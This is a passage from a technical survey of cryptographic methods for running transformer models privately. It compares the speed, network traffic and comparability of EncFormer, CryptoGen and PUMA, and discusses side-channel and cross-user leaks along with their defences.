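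EncFormer takes 2.1 minutes to run one pass through BERT-base with 128 input tokens on a 1 Gbps local network, and 8.9 minutes at 100 Mbps with a round-trip time of 80 ms. These times combine computation measured on an Nvidia A100 GPU with network time calculated from the number of rounds and bytes. The joint computation of softmax and GELU causes 2.2 GB of traffic, and conversions add about a tenth to that. An ordinary pass takes 4.5 ms on the same GPU, so EncFormer is about 28,000 times slower on the local network.

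### Generating text with an encrypted cache

EncFormer's tests cover a single pass over the input, but generating an answer takes one pass per token. Hybrids designed to classify text have to reprocess the whole text on each pass, which an ordinary server avoids by keeping a KV cache. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoGen, a hybrid that keeps an encrypted KV cache.

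During prefill, the efficient layout puts one feature of many tokens into each ciphertext. Because this would leave most slots empty during decode, CryptoGen then switches to a layout that keeps all the features of one token together. For a 128-token prompt, this reduces the multiplications for one weight matrix from 768 to 64 per new token. The cache consists of one part in each layout, and CryptoGen generates a token as follows:

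1. The server computes the new token's query, key and value under encryption.
2. It compares the query with the prompt's keys. It copies one feature of the query across a whole ciphertext, multiplies it by the ciphertext that holds the same feature for the prompt tokens, and repeats this for every feature. Adding up the products gives the scores for many prompt tokens at once.
3. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens generated so far. These have the same layout as the query, so it multiplies them directly and adds up each token's products by rotating the ciphertext by 1, 2, 4 and more slots. For 64 features this takes six rotations.
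4. The server and the user's device convert the scores to shares, compute softmax and convert the result back. The server uses the resulting weights to combine the cached values.
5. The server moves the new key and value into the next free slots of the cache. A ciphertext has 8,192 slots and each attention head has 64 features, so there is room for 128 tokens.

Every operation adds noise to the cached ciphertexts, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt. Before that happens, the server masks them and sends them to the user's device, which decrypts them, encrypts them again and sends them back. This exchange took less than 1% of the total time for texts of up to 512 tokens.

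Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues ran the small GPT-2 model on a 16-core CPU and compared CryptoGen with BOLT, which they had adapted to generate text. The time for one of the model's 12 layers was:

| Text length | BOLT | CryptoGen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.9 s | 9.6 s | 1.2 |
| 128 tokens | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 1.7 |
| 256 tokens | 81.1 s | 33.8 s | 2.4 |
| 512 tokens | 225.7 s | 65.6 s | 3.4 |

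For all 12 layers, this comes to 3.3 minutes per token at a length of 128 and 13 minutes at 512. The paper's main claim is a speed-up of 4.4 to 7.6 times for 128 to 512 tokens, more than double the speed-up calculated from these timings. It doesn't report the amount of network traffic or the network speed, although the system depends on both. Perplexity barely changed on two text datasets (from 30.63 to 30.66 on one) and rose from 53.65 to 54.64 on a third.

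### Why the speed-ups can't be ranked

PUMA, EncFormer and CryptoGen have all run the small GPT-2 model on a text of 64 tokens:

| | PUMA | EncFormer | CryptoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 s | 96 s | 115 s |
| Traffic | 7.8 GB | 1.0 GB | no figure |
| Parties | three servers | user and provider | user and provider |
| Work done | reads 64 tokens, produces one | reads 64 tokens | adds one token to a cached text |
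| Functions | close approximations | simplified, with retraining | close approximations |
| Network | 5 Gbps, 1 ms | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms | no figure |
| Hardware | CPUs | GPU | CPU |

By time alone, PUMA, the oldest of the three systems, is the fastest, partly because its users trust that no two of its three servers cooperate. The other two systems don't require that trust. But sending PUMA's 7.8 GB over a single 100 Mbps link would take more than ten minutes, while EncFormer's whole computation takes 3.2 minutes at that speed.

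Das and colleagues compare systems by eight criteria:

- which data stay secret
- who the parties are and how they may misbehave
- which model runs, and on what task
- how closely it matches the original model
- which costs the figures include
- whether the time is for one request or an average over many
- the network
- whether the paper reports latency, traffic and rounds

No two of the three systems in the table meet all of these conditions. PUMA has a different arrangement of parties from the other two. EncFormer and CryptoGen have the same arrangement, but they do different work with different functions. Even if those matched, CryptoGen's missing network figures would rule out a firm comparison.

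Such mismatches are common. Of the 1,891 pairs that Das and colleagues checked, 1,422 conflict on the parties or their behaviour, and 999 conflict on how closely the model matches the original. Only 395 pairs have the same kind of workload. Only one pair meets all eight criteria. One team in that pair had reimplemented the other's system, but the two papers still differ on whether latency includes the user's preparation. BOLT and BumbleBee, which papers often compare, meet six of the criteria, but BOLT's paper doesn't specify whether its time is an average, and BumbleBee's reports communication rounds only for individual components.

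The choice of software can affect speed more than a new protocol does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also rebuilt EncFormer with a slower encryption library to compare it fairly with two systems that use only homomorphic encryption. With that library, a layer of BERT-base took 180 seconds, about 17 times as long as in their main tests. EncFormer was still 3.5 times as fast as THOR, which spent more than half of its 623 seconds per layer on bootstrapping. This comparison is better evidence for hybrids than those with BOLT and BumbleBee, whose times the researchers copied from the original papers.

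Das and colleagues found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 systems, but none of the headline speed-ups came from that progress alone. Since 2024, the largest conventional model run with full protection has had 13 billion parameters. They project that a model with 70 billion parameters would need 27 minutes and 21 GB per token with PUMA's approach, and 2.3 hours per token with BumbleBee's. They extrapolated these figures from much smaller models, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

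### How one user's text can still affect another

If the user's device holds one of the shares, a fault that sends Alice's data to Bob gives him only random numbers. If three servers hold all the shares, a software bug that makes them all send Bob their shares of Alice's answer lets him add the shares up and read it, because no key protects them.

A tampered model file can leak one user's data to another when the servers process several users in one batch. Copying Alice's row over Bob's only rearranges numbers, so the servers can do it on secret shares without communicating or seeing what they copy. Honest servers would still make the copy because it is part of the model file. Running each user's request separately prevents this, as does checking the file beforehand with a tool like the one from Küchler and colleagues.

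The protocols described so far do the same work for any two prompts of equal length, so a prompt's content doesn't affect how long others wait. This changes if the system drops tokens based on their content. CipherPrune, a hybrid protocol from 2025, removes less important tokens during the computation to save work. The later layers can only do less work if the parties know how many tokens are left, and this number depends on the text. If two prompts have 128 tokens each and one keeps 90 while the other keeps 40, an attention head computes 8,100 scores for the first and 1,600 for the second. The server can see this difference, and a user waiting in the queue may be able to detect it from the delay. Keeping a fixed number of tokens in every layer would prevent this leak, at the risk of dropping tokens that some prompts need.

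### Schemes that only disguise the input

Some faster schemes let a party compute on readable numbers after disguising them. In *CENTAUR* (2024), one party sees the attention scores in shuffled order and computes softmax directly, which works because shuffling the scores shuffles the results in the same way. STIP also shuffles the data and the weights, while Cascade (2025) distributes a prompt's tokens among several machines so that none of them gets the whole text. These methods avoid most of the cryptographic work, but they are secure only if the disguise is hard to undo. Kei and Chow object that STIP doesn't meet the standard guarantees of multi-party computation. Shuffling leaves the values unchanged, so they can still identify the input. Das and colleagues cite two attacks from 2026. One recovered model weights despite shuffling, and the other reconstructed inputs from the activations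 of a model split between a user and a server. These attacks don't establish how safe Cascade is, but its machines also work on readable activations, so it isn't a substitute for encryption or secret sharing when the text is confidential.
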